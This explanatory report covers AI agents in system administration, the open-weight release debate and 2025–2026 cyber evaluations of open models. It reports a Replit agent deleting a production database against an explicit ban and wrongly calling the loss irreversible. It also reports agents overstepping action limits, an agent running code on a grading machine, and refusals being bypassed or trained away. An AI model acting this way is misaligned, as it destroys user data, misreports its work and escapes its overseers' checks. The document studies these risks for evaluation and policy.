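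Suppose a shop's website fails because someone has cut its maximum number of database connections from 100 to 5. An agent raises the limit in the running program, and the errors stop. The repair would pass in AIOpsLab, because every service is up, and in ITBench, because the alert has cleared. But if the agent didn't save the new limit in a configuration file, the limit will be lost at the next restart and the website will fail again. Incident-Arena would catch the mistake because its test includes a restart.

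GPT-6 Astra had the best result, 64.3%, in one of its higher reasoning settings. Averaged over all settings, it scored 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 54%, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 31%. The agents usually found a correct first step quickly, after a median of 3.3 minutes. But of the 1,638 attempts that included every step of the reference solution, only 59% passed. In about half of the remaining 672, the agent's only mistake was to stop before the service had recovered. Nearly all the others failed a safety check, often because the agent kept changing things after the fix.

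### Does programming practice carry over?

All these benchmarks compare finished models, whose training mixed programs, forum threads, terminal practice and much else. A direct test of transfer from programming to administration would train a model further on programming tasks alone and measure its administration skill before and after. TerminalWorld, ITBench, AIOpsLab and Incident-Arena include no such experiment. Shen and colleagues' training raised a model's score on compiling software, but system administration was the largest category in their practice tasks, so that result is weak evidence about transfer.

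The indirect evidence is mixed. In ITBench, GPT-4o succeeded on 24.7% of compliance tasks, where much of the work is writing rules and scripts, and on 11.4% of repairs. This fits the idea that coding skill carries over best when the administrator's job is to write code, though the compliance tasks may have been easier. The low scripting scores in TerminalWorld are evidence against that idea.

Programming skill may also transfer less well to repairing systems. *AIOpsLab* found that feedback from the environment helps agents less in operations than in coding. A failed unit test often shows which function failed and what value it should have returned, but a command on a server can finish with exit status zero while the website stays down, and the cause may be on another machine.

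### What carries over badly

Public text explains how the web server nginx works, but it doesn't record facts specific to one company, such as that the payment server must never restart on a Friday or that a script called temp.sh produces the monthly invoices. TerminalWorld misses much of this knowledge because it excludes recordings that depended on proprietary software or could not be reproduced in a container.

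*Diviner* (2026) describes one way to supply **local knowledge**. Its diagnostic agent, already used on large-scale infrastructure, finds the exact root cause in 45% of scored cases and points in a useful direction in 60%. More than 100 rounds of updates produced about 30 proposed new skills, and operators adopted changes only after they passed a replay test and a human approved them. Early results suggest that diagnoses with updated skills are 20% to 40% better. The time from detecting an incident to bringing it under control was about 52% shorter with the agent, though other changes may explain part of this observed difference.

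Agents often act even when they lack local knowledge. Fu and colleagues cite a study by Ji and colleagues in which coding agents received incomplete instructions for operations work and overstepped the limits on their actions in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

**Changes that nobody can undo** are another weak point. A programmer who breaks a file can usually restore the last version from the repository, but an administrator can recover deleted customer records only from a backup, and can't recall a mistaken email to 10,000 customers. Reward training gives a model little experience of such changes because each attempt starts in a fresh container, so an agent that wipes a database during training loses only one reward. In another study that Fu and colleagues cite, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults on live databases, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

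In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose agent builds and runs web applications. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but this ban existed only as text in the prompt, and the agent still had access to the production database, which held the application's live data. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent then ran a command that deleted the database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrote that the deletion was irreversible, but Lemkin tried the rollback function and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from production ones.

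**Delayed faults** are harder to test. On the server with the full disk, deleting the large log solves the problem for now, but the disk will be full again in a week unless someone fixes the failed request that filled the log. A training program that scores the server at the end of the attempt would reward the deletion.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks its 12 infrastructure tasks again under sustained load and after a restart. *SREGym* includes metastable failures, which continue after their original cause has gone. For example, a brief slowdown may lead thousands of programs to repeat their requests, and the repeated requests then keep the service overloaded. In *Incident-Arena*, 782 of the 1,948 failures involved a repair that was in place when the agent finished but didn't survive a restart or the next trigger. But its observation period is only three minutes, so it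 can't detect a fault that first appears overnight.

### The same actions in an intruder's hands

An intruder who has just got into a machine usually knows less about it than its administrator does. Much of what follows is ordinary administration for a different purpose:

| Action | Why an administrator does it | Why an intruder does it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what a machine runs | To see which programs need updates | To look for old programs with known flaws |
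| Reading its configuration | To find the setting behind a failure | To learn where the data is and which other machines accept connections from this one |
| Using credentials, such as passwords and keys | To log in for maintenance or connect one program to another | To act as the person or program they belong to |
| Moving between hosts (machines on a network) | To install the same update on many servers | To reach a machine with more valuable data or wider access |
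| Scheduling jobs | To run backups at night | To regain access after a restart |

Intruders often use the administrator's tools, a practice that security specialists call living off the land. In May 2023, Microsoft and the cyber security agencies of the United States and several allies described Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that had broken into American infrastructure organisations. The group relied heavily on tools built into Windows. Using such tools leaves little malware for antivirus software to recognise, and the commands in the logs can look like maintenance.

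Only authorisation separates legitimate use from misuse. An administrator who logs in at 3 a.m. to fix a server and a thief who logs in with her stolen password may leave identical log entries under her name. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to attack its systems, may use a real exploit with full permission. The Replit agent had valid access to the database but had been explicitly told not to change anything.

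A model's prompt can't establish whether a user is authorized to work on a server, because anyone can type that they own it. One TerminalWorld task asks for the passwords in a recording of network traffic. An administrator might want them to prove that a website sends passwords unencrypted, while an intruder might want to use them. A company that hosts a model can at least ask its customers for proof that they control the systems involved.

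Filters on commercial models also have trouble with the overlap. Fu and colleagues' tasks concern only repairs, but the providers' cyber safeguards occasionally refused them. The researchers retried each refused task up to three times, which usually worked. Conversely, in an earlier version of the tasks, an agent used a flaw in the test environment to run code on the machine that graded the repairs.

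Jha and colleagues acknowledge that agents that do well on their benchmark would probably also be more useful for attacks. They published their agents partly so that researchers and lawmakers could use them to study what limits such systems need.

### What intrusion needs beyond administration

An administrator mostly deals with flaws that other people have found, by reading the notice and installing the update. Finding a new flaw means examining a program for things it allows that its author never intended, which depends more on understanding code than on running servers.

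**Writing an exploit** is a further step. Someone might find that an overlong message crashes a program, but a crash doesn't give them control of the machine. To get control, they may have to work out how the program arranges its memory, get around the operating system's protections and make the method work reliably on a machine they can't inspect. This takes low-level programming and a lot of debugging, so coding practice probably helps more than practice at administration.

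**Avoiding detection** has little equivalent in honest work. Administrators generally want a record of every change so colleagues can see what happened. An intruder needs to know what each action leaves in the logs, what sets off an alert, and what counts as normal for the account they have taken over. Mistakes are also more serious for an intruder, whose first wrong command may alert the defenders, while an agent repairing a server can try five before finding the right one. Most terminal training rewards only the final result, so it doesn't teach a model to work quietly. Cyber ranges can test these skills together with the administrative ones.

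Some intrusions require little or no skill at finding flaws or writing exploits. A person who has bought a working password can log in, copy every file the account is allowed to read, and leave. Other intruders use a published exploit against a server whose owner never installed the update. A model that is good at system administration but poor at writing exploits could still help with both kinds of intrusion.

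## 2023 to 2025: the first tests and arguments about releasing code-capable weights

In July 2023, Meta published the weights of Llama 2, a general-purpose language model. Nobody had good measurements of how much a downloadable model would help someone break into computers, so the early debate was largely about how developers should make release decisions without them.

### The irreversibility argument

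In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some highly capable models would be too risky to release openly, at least at first. By "highly capable" they meant models that do well at a broad range of cognitive tasks, often matching or outperforming people. They accepted that openness had done more good than harm so far, and that existing models arguably didn't pose the most extreme risks, such as serious attacks on infrastructure. But they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might pose such risks.

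Their central reason was that a release cannot be undone, and people who want a dangerous ability have no reason to switch to a safer version. A safety update to a model often removes one of its abilities, unlike a patch for ordinary software, which usually protects the person who installs it.

A developer can't reverse the decision to publish a model's weights, but it can hold them back and still publish them next year, when it knows more about the danger. That is a reason to wait when the risk is uncertain. But while the developer waits, researchers and small companies go without the model, and another developer may publish a similar one anyway.

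Seger and colleagues didn't expect cost to stop many attackers. They estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model had cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, but that anyone could run the finished model on rented chips for about $4 an hour. An attacker looking for one critical flaw might not need to run it for long.

Supporters of open models often point to open-source software, where outsiders find and fix flaws because they can read the code. Seger and colleagues answered with Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis of whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers would probably find many software flaws anyway, and a patch usually fixes the flaw completely and spreads through automatic updates. Faults in AI models are harder to repair, partly because nobody understands well how the models work inside. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that releasing capable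 models would probably favour attackers.

The comparison only partly fits cyber security. Most of the flaws that intruders exploit are in ordinary software, and defenders can use the same open-weight model to find and patch them. The outcome then depends on who acts faster, and many organisations take a long time to install patches.

Seger and colleagues recommended that developers assess what a model could do after others train it further, as well as what it can do at release. As alternatives to open release, they suggested widening access in stages and giving vetted researchers special access. They also wanted governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough.

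### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, agreed that releasing weights is irreversible. But they argued that the risk of a release should depend on how much harm it adds to what people could already do with closed models, web searches and other existing tools. They called this the marginal risk and proposed six steps for assessing it. One of their own examples is the use of models to find software flaws automatically:

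| Step | Question | Kapoor and colleagues' answer for finding flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or states search software for flaws |
| 2. Existing risk | How serious is the threat without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one usable flaw |
| 3. Existing defences | What limits the harm now? | Layers of security, defenders' own scanning, and rewards for reporting flaws |
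| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known case of malicious users succeeding with one |
| 5. Ease of defence | Can defences adapt to the new risk? | Defenders can use models too, and have better access to their own systems |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What does the conclusion depend on? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them |

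They concluded that the marginal risk of releasing open weights was low at the time. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, had been finding flaws long before language models could. Keeping models closed didn't fully solve the problem either, because providers can't easily tell a criminal looking for flaws from a company checking its own software.

The answer in step 4 dates from February 2024, and the absence of known cases is weak evidence when users run their models privately. Step 6 also includes the assumption that better models won't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The conclusion needs revising if that assumption fails, which is presumably why Kapoor and colleagues wanted analysts to write such assumptions down.

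Kapoor and colleagues judged six of seven earlier misuse studies incomplete. They said the one on cyber security, by Seger and colleagues, lacked an account of existing risk, evidence of marginal risk, and a statement of uncertainty. The criticism about uncertainty seems harsh, because Seger and colleagues had hedged their conclusion about attackers and defenders. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong, but is insufficient to show that open models increase the risk.

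The framework doesn't settle whether a model should be released. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that it provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, leaves out what society loses when a developer withholds a model, and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Seger and colleagues' argument is strongest for these unforeseen dangers.

### Coding help for attackers

Kapoor and colleagues said that writing malware should be analyzed separately from finding software flaws. Their steps can apply to a thief with little programming skill who wants a program that copies documents from other people's computers.

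The thief can already buy finished malware, find some in public repositories, or ask a closed model, which will often write a program that copies files because backup tools need the same code. Existing defences, such as limits on which files an account can read, work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the program. An open-weight model gives the thief more privacy, and no provider can cut off access. It can also keep rewriting the program to get past antivirus software, which Chen and colleagues named as a possible exception in 2021. Defenders can respond by watching what programs do.

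Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. In an invented example, 100 such thieves look for a program in a year. With web searches and criminal markets, 70 get one that works. Closed models raise the number to 80, existing open-weight models to 82, and a new open-weight model to 84. The new model's marginal risk is 14 more successful thieves compared with the web and markets, 4 more compared with closed models, and 2 more compared with existing open-weight models.

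The last of these baselines can hide a gradual rise. If five developers in turn each publish a model that helps two more thieves than the previous one, each can truthfully say it added little, but together they have helped ten.

### The NTIA report

In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the Commerce Department for a report on open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments and published its conclusions in July 2024.

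NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect evidence through research and, if appropriate, compulsory audits, evaluate that evidence against benchmarks, and be ready to restrict access or take other measures if the risks grew. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) advised the government not to restrict the weights of currently available models in the meantime.

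NTIA argued for this on the grounds that open weights let organisations with less money take part in AI research, reduce the market power of a few large developers, and let people use a model without sharing their data. It adopted the marginal-risk approach partly to avoid stricter rules for open models than for other systems with similar risks. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA as saying that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", even for someone who could predict perfectly how well future models would perform.

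The report acknowledges a weakness in this plan, which is that evidence justifying restrictions might appear only after someone had developed or released a model with the dangerous ability. Seger and colleagues had raised the same problem about open weights.

One of NTIA's recommendations, to measure the lag between closed and open-weight models, is a partial answer. If closed models usually acquire a skill first, the government gets some warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. But the warning is useful only if the government can act within the lag. If the lag is six months, and testing and making a rule take nine, the weights will be public before the rule is in place.

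The report was also limited to models with at least tens of billions of weights, because it followed the executive order's definition of dual-use foundation models. That limit would exclude the 9-billion-weight model that Ivison and colleagues later trained to pass a third of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

### Why refusals depend on who holds the weights

Further training can undo a model's refusals because the post-training that produced them usually leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. While a developer keeps the weights private, it decides who can train the model further and on what. After a release, refusals are in effect a default setting that the user can change. NTIA notes that someone who alters a model can then distribute it freely, so only one person needs to remove the refusals.

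Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its researchers confirmed that further training could cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while keeping its scores on general tests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Other people had already published "uncensored" versions of several open-weight models.

Refusals may protect less in cyber security than in biology. The gpt-oss model OpenAI planned to release scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. On the company's cyber tests it never refused, and the closed model o3 refused 0.7% of the time. A request to break into a practice system looks like legitimate security work, and often is. Removing a model's refusals therefore changes little if the model already helps with most of these requests. This is one reason some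 researchers try to filter dangerous material out of the training data or make the weights harder to retrain.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had typically reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss could become if other people modified it, so they trained it to be as capable as possible at biology and at attacking computers. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, strong training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and who could collect specialised data but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

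For the cyber part, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. In these contest exercises, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program, or solves a related puzzle, to obtain a hidden piece of text called the flag. The subjects included cryptography, web applications and taking programs apart to see how they work. The model practised in a terminal with security-testing tools installed, much like the terminal agents described earlier. It could also search the web, although OpenAI blocked sites that contained the answers.

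The researchers reserved the professional-level challenges for the final test and counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. The training appeared to raise the score slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error. According to OpenAI's model card, the specially trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3.

The other test used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes several steps. In the hardest one, the agent had to break into an online shop and move between several machines, using flaws in the website and leaked credentials. Every model scored 0% on all five ranges without help. The two documents differ on the results when models received a rough plan of attack. Wallace and colleagues imply that some attempts then succeeded, but according to the model card, no model solved any scenario even with hints.

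The team tried several other ways to raise the scores, but none added more than four percentage points. One was distillation, in which gpt-oss learned from successful contest sessions by a predecessor of o3. Another had the model propose several next commands at each step and choose the best. Web access also helped little. The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing found helpful information in only 4%.

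The model waited too long for slow commands, misused its tools, gave up on promising approaches and sometimes guessed the flag. Most of its failures had little to do with security knowledge. It already had a lot of general agent training, which Wallace and colleagues thought was why security training added so little.

They also estimated how far repeated attempts would help, using the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

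Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α adjusts for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. Suppose p is 5%. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and 100 of them give a 99% chance of at least one success. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts count as only 10 independent ones, and the chance falls to 40%. The team estimated from the actual scores that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

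OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even after this training, the model did not reach the company's "High" level for biological or cyber risk, which is reserved for models that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights on 5 August 2025. Outside reviewers, including the evaluation organisation METR, had seen a draft and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them but declined to apply a stronger harness across all its tests.

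Wallace and colleagues called the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss small. In biology, they compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and found that on most tests at least one of them scored about as well as the version of gpt-oss OpenAI was releasing. In cyber security, they compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the study does not measure how much cyber capability gpt-oss added beyond the open-weight models people could already download.

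### What the test says about later users

The study is good evidence about what most attackers could have done with gpt-oss soon after its release, because OpenAI had better training software than nearly any criminal group, knew the model well, and still gained little. The study is much weaker evidence about the most the model could ever do.

More money would buy more and better training material. OpenAI's training set was small, and Wallace and colleagues note that it contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. A state agency that collects such flaws could build a set that includes them.

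Better tools might matter more. OpenAI used a simple harness, and researchers had earlier improved results by dividing an attack among several cooperating agents. A better harness might also correct the model's common failures, such as giving up too early. If so, security knowledge that was of little use in August 2025 could become useful later without any change to the weights.

However, an attacker with better tools would probably not stay with gpt-oss, because a stronger open-weight model would be easier to use than an old one that needs expensive retraining. The extra risk from any one release therefore tends to shrink as others overtake it. The series of releases is a greater concern. Wallace and colleagues warned that it could reach a dangerous level without any single large step, and they thought even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace.

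The scores also leave out some forms of help. A score of 0% shows that a model can't finish an attack alone, but not how close it came. Contest challenges don't test whether a model can help a person with a stolen password find the valuable files, a task that may require only ordinary administration skill. Wallace and colleagues focused on advanced attackers automating their operations because they expected such attackers to cause most catastrophic cyber harm.

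### LameHug and PromptLock

In July 2025, Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware called LameHug, often described as the first known malware to get its commands from a language model. According to CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), someone posing as a ministry representative had emailed it to government bodies in an attached archive. CERT-UA had moderate confidence in linking the attack to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence.

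The LameHug malware sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's open-weight coding model, through Hugging Face, an online host for AI models. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, the model returned one-line Windows commands for collecting system information and documents from particular folders. The descriptions of what the commands should do were fixed text inside the malware, according to a copy of the notice in the AI Incident Database.

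This is close to the task Lin and colleagues set in 2018 with NL2Bash, which was to turn a short description into a single command. The attackers could have written the commands themselves and put them in the malware. Using a model may have made the commands vary enough to avoid some antivirus checks, but it also made the malware depend on an outside service that could log its requests or cut it off.

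With LameHug, attackers tried an open-weight model against real government targets, but the case doesn't establish that the model made the attack more harmful or that open weights were essential. The attackers used a hosted copy, so they gave up the privacy of running the model themselves. A closed model might well have answered the same requests, since many of the commands have ordinary administrative uses.

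The following month, the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock used OpenAI's newly released gpt-oss-20b. ESET had not found any attack that used the program, and researchers at New York University then identified it as a prototype they had built for a study.

*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) reports that modest open-weight models could direct a ransomware attack in a controlled setting, from examining the machine to writing a ransom note suited to the victim. The prototype did not try to stay on a machine, spread to others or use advanced methods to avoid detection, all of which real intruders often need to do.

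The study claims that this kind of automation makes ransomware easier for newcomers. But security researchers built the prototype, so its success is weak evidence of what a newcomer could do, and newcomers could already buy finished ransomware. Testing the claim would require comparing newcomers who have the model with newcomers who have only the existing tools. PromptLock is evidence that the method can work, but it was not a real attack.

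## 2026: how close open-weight models came in attack skill, and what followed

OpenAI's specially trained version of gpt-oss failed all five of the company's cyber ranges in 2025. In July 2026, government testers reported that an open-weight model had completed a 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The ranges were different, so the results can't be compared directly, and closed models had improved over the same period. NTIA had recommended a more useful measure, the time between a closed model reaching a level of skill and an open-weight model matching it.

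### AISI's study of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of this lag in cyber skill. It tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each may have been the most capable open-weight model at attacking computers when it came out.

Part of the study used what AISI calls narrow tasks, which each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, working out what a program does without its source code, or breaking weak encryption. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so it could compare the results with those of older models. It classes 18 of the 70 as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for someone with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million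 tokens per attempt.

At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other part used cyber ranges. The main one, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections, with a planned attack path of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

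On this range GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. The difference matters for predicting what the next model will be able to do, because ordinary training on long terminal tasks could fix the planning problem without any training in attacks.

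AISI estimated an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 2025 figures come from internal tests that AISI hasn't published in detail, so outsiders can't check how comparable the two ranges are. The new estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On "The Last Ones", V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at cyber tasks even when new. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on that test.

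AISI also compared costs, using the prices that developers advertise for their own hosted services:

| Model | Range attempt of 100 million tokens | Narrow task, in matched comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The last column covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. The pairs are Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.5 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt at the range, someone could pay for about 71 attempts with V4-Pro, though the extra attempts would help less if the model got stuck at the same step each time. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so its costs may have differed from these, as would the costs of running a model on private machines.

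The study has several limits, most of which AISI states. The ranges had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

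In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps, which is the most important limit on that finding. AISI said its results could not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jumps.

### CAISI on GLM-5.2

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model's cyber skill was similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. Its overall ability was closest to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it, so the model was evidently closer to the frontier at attacking computers than at most other things.

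CAISI's scores show how far ahead the newer closed models already were:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (285 security contest problems) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting command-line tools in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
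| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported bugs) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, comes up repeatedly in the debate over open weights. It tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself, and it has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Each flaw has 16 milestones, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker chooses, and CAISI's score is the percentage of milestones reached. A model can therefore score 20% without building a complete exploit.

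GLM-5.2 was 14 points behind Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 38 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. Models can pick up the answers to public tests from their training data, so the private test is probably the better guide, though the two also measure different kinds of work. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 as similar at cyber tasks, but says GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on a private CAISI programming test. Models with similar attack skill can therefore differ in programming skill, but this comparison doesn't show whether a developer could keep one skill and remove the other.

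To combine many tests, CAISI uses a method based on item response theory, a statistical technique from educational testing that estimates the ability of a test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. On CAISI's scale, if one model is Δ points above another, its odds of solving a task are higher by a factor of

10^(Δ/400)

Suppose a model solves a certain task 20% of the time, which means odds of 1 to 4. A model 400 points higher has ten times those odds, or 10 to 4, so it solves the task about 71% of the time. Once every model has a score on this scale, CAISI can draw a trend line through the best American models and compare a new Chinese model with that line.

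### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation, appeared on 23 July, so the public had some independent results four days before the deadline.

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not reach the last milestone, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20. All of K3's score came from partial progress, some of which might help a skilled person complete an attack but much of which would be useless to a newcomer.

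On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. One success in ten gives a very imprecise estimate of K3's success rate, with the usual 95% confidence interval running from below 1% to about 45%. But it was enough for UK AISI / CAISI to conclude that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help, once someone had given it access and told it to attack.

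The institutes call these results preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of the way K3 was hosted, and K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone. They also tested the American models without the outer layer of safeguards that the public versions have, to measure the most those models could do.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's odd mix of skills. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, as the White House alleged, the training data would have contained plenty of programming but little advanced attack work, because Anthropic blocks such requests. This is plausible, but Moonshot might instead have put less effort into attack skills. American agencies also accused Z.ai of distilling closed models, and Z.ai's next model was good at building complete exploits. Either Z.ai's model got this skill mainly from other sources, or distilling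 guarded models limited it less than The Decoder's explanation requires.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after a short delay for security testing. The model has 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as K3, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In an assessment of 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that CAISI put the model about four months behind the American frontier.

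Four months earlier, Claude Mythos Preview was among the most capable models. In April, Anthropic had described it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help, and had limited access to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. If CAISI is right, an open-weight model had now made the jump that AISI's July study could not predict.

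*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, reports the results of tests Anthropic ran itself. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410 (14%). With this many attempts, a difference of six could easily be chance. On one of Anthropic's own benchmarks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

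These percentages are not directly comparable with CAISI's, because Anthropic counted only complete exploits, while CAISI's ExploitBench scores include partial progress. By September, closed models had advanced beyond Mythos Preview, so tying with it did not put GLM-5.3 at the frontier. In separate tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading American models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

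Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model directly. In one session, GLM-5.3 spent about a day on a browser's code, found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working exploit, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. In another, a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two flaws that were already public. This took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's time and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The people involved were professional security researchers who knew what to ask for and could recognise a promising result, so a newcomer might have achieved much less with the same 20 minutes.

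Fasano and colleagues also found that simple methods usually got past the model's refusals but did not work on Anthropic's protected models.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it chose which tests to run and which sessions to describe. It also has a reason to show that a model like Mythos is dangerous without restrictions, because it has imposed such restrictions on its own customers. But reporting that a freely available model nearly equals its own restricted one is poor advertising for Anthropic. Findings from two government bodies also support its general finding. Kumari reports that Anthropic's findings broadly matched CAISI's. On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation that found GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than twice its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). I therefore trust the general finding more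 than any single figure in Anthropic's account.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 lags by about four months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the lag in cyber skill at six to seven months. Both estimates could be right, because there are several reasonable ways to measure the gap between the same two models.

The choice of tests probably matters most. AISI tested one model in one study and found a lag of four months on its narrow tasks and nearly seven on its range. Epoch AI's cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test building exploits, while CAISI's aggregate also includes contest problems. In July, open-weight models looked worst at building exploits, with K3 scoring less than half as much as the leading American models, so an index that gives that skill more weight would tend to show a longer lag. Estimates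 for general ability differ too. Open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of overall capability since January 2026, while CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind in general skills.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. AISI compares the release dates of an open-weight model and a closed model with similar scores, which gives the lag on the day the open-weight model comes out, when it is shortest. Suppose that model matches a closed model released four months earlier, and the next open-weight model is three months away. The best open-weight model stays the same until then, so the lag grows to seven months. AISI's method would give a lag of four months, but the average over the period is five and a half.

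Analysts also have to decide which closed models to count. CAISI's frontier includes models that only vetted users can access. That makes sense for judging what is technically possible, but a company without access can't use Mythos Preview to find flaws in its own systems. Its head start over attackers who use open-weight models may be shorter than four months, or it may have none.

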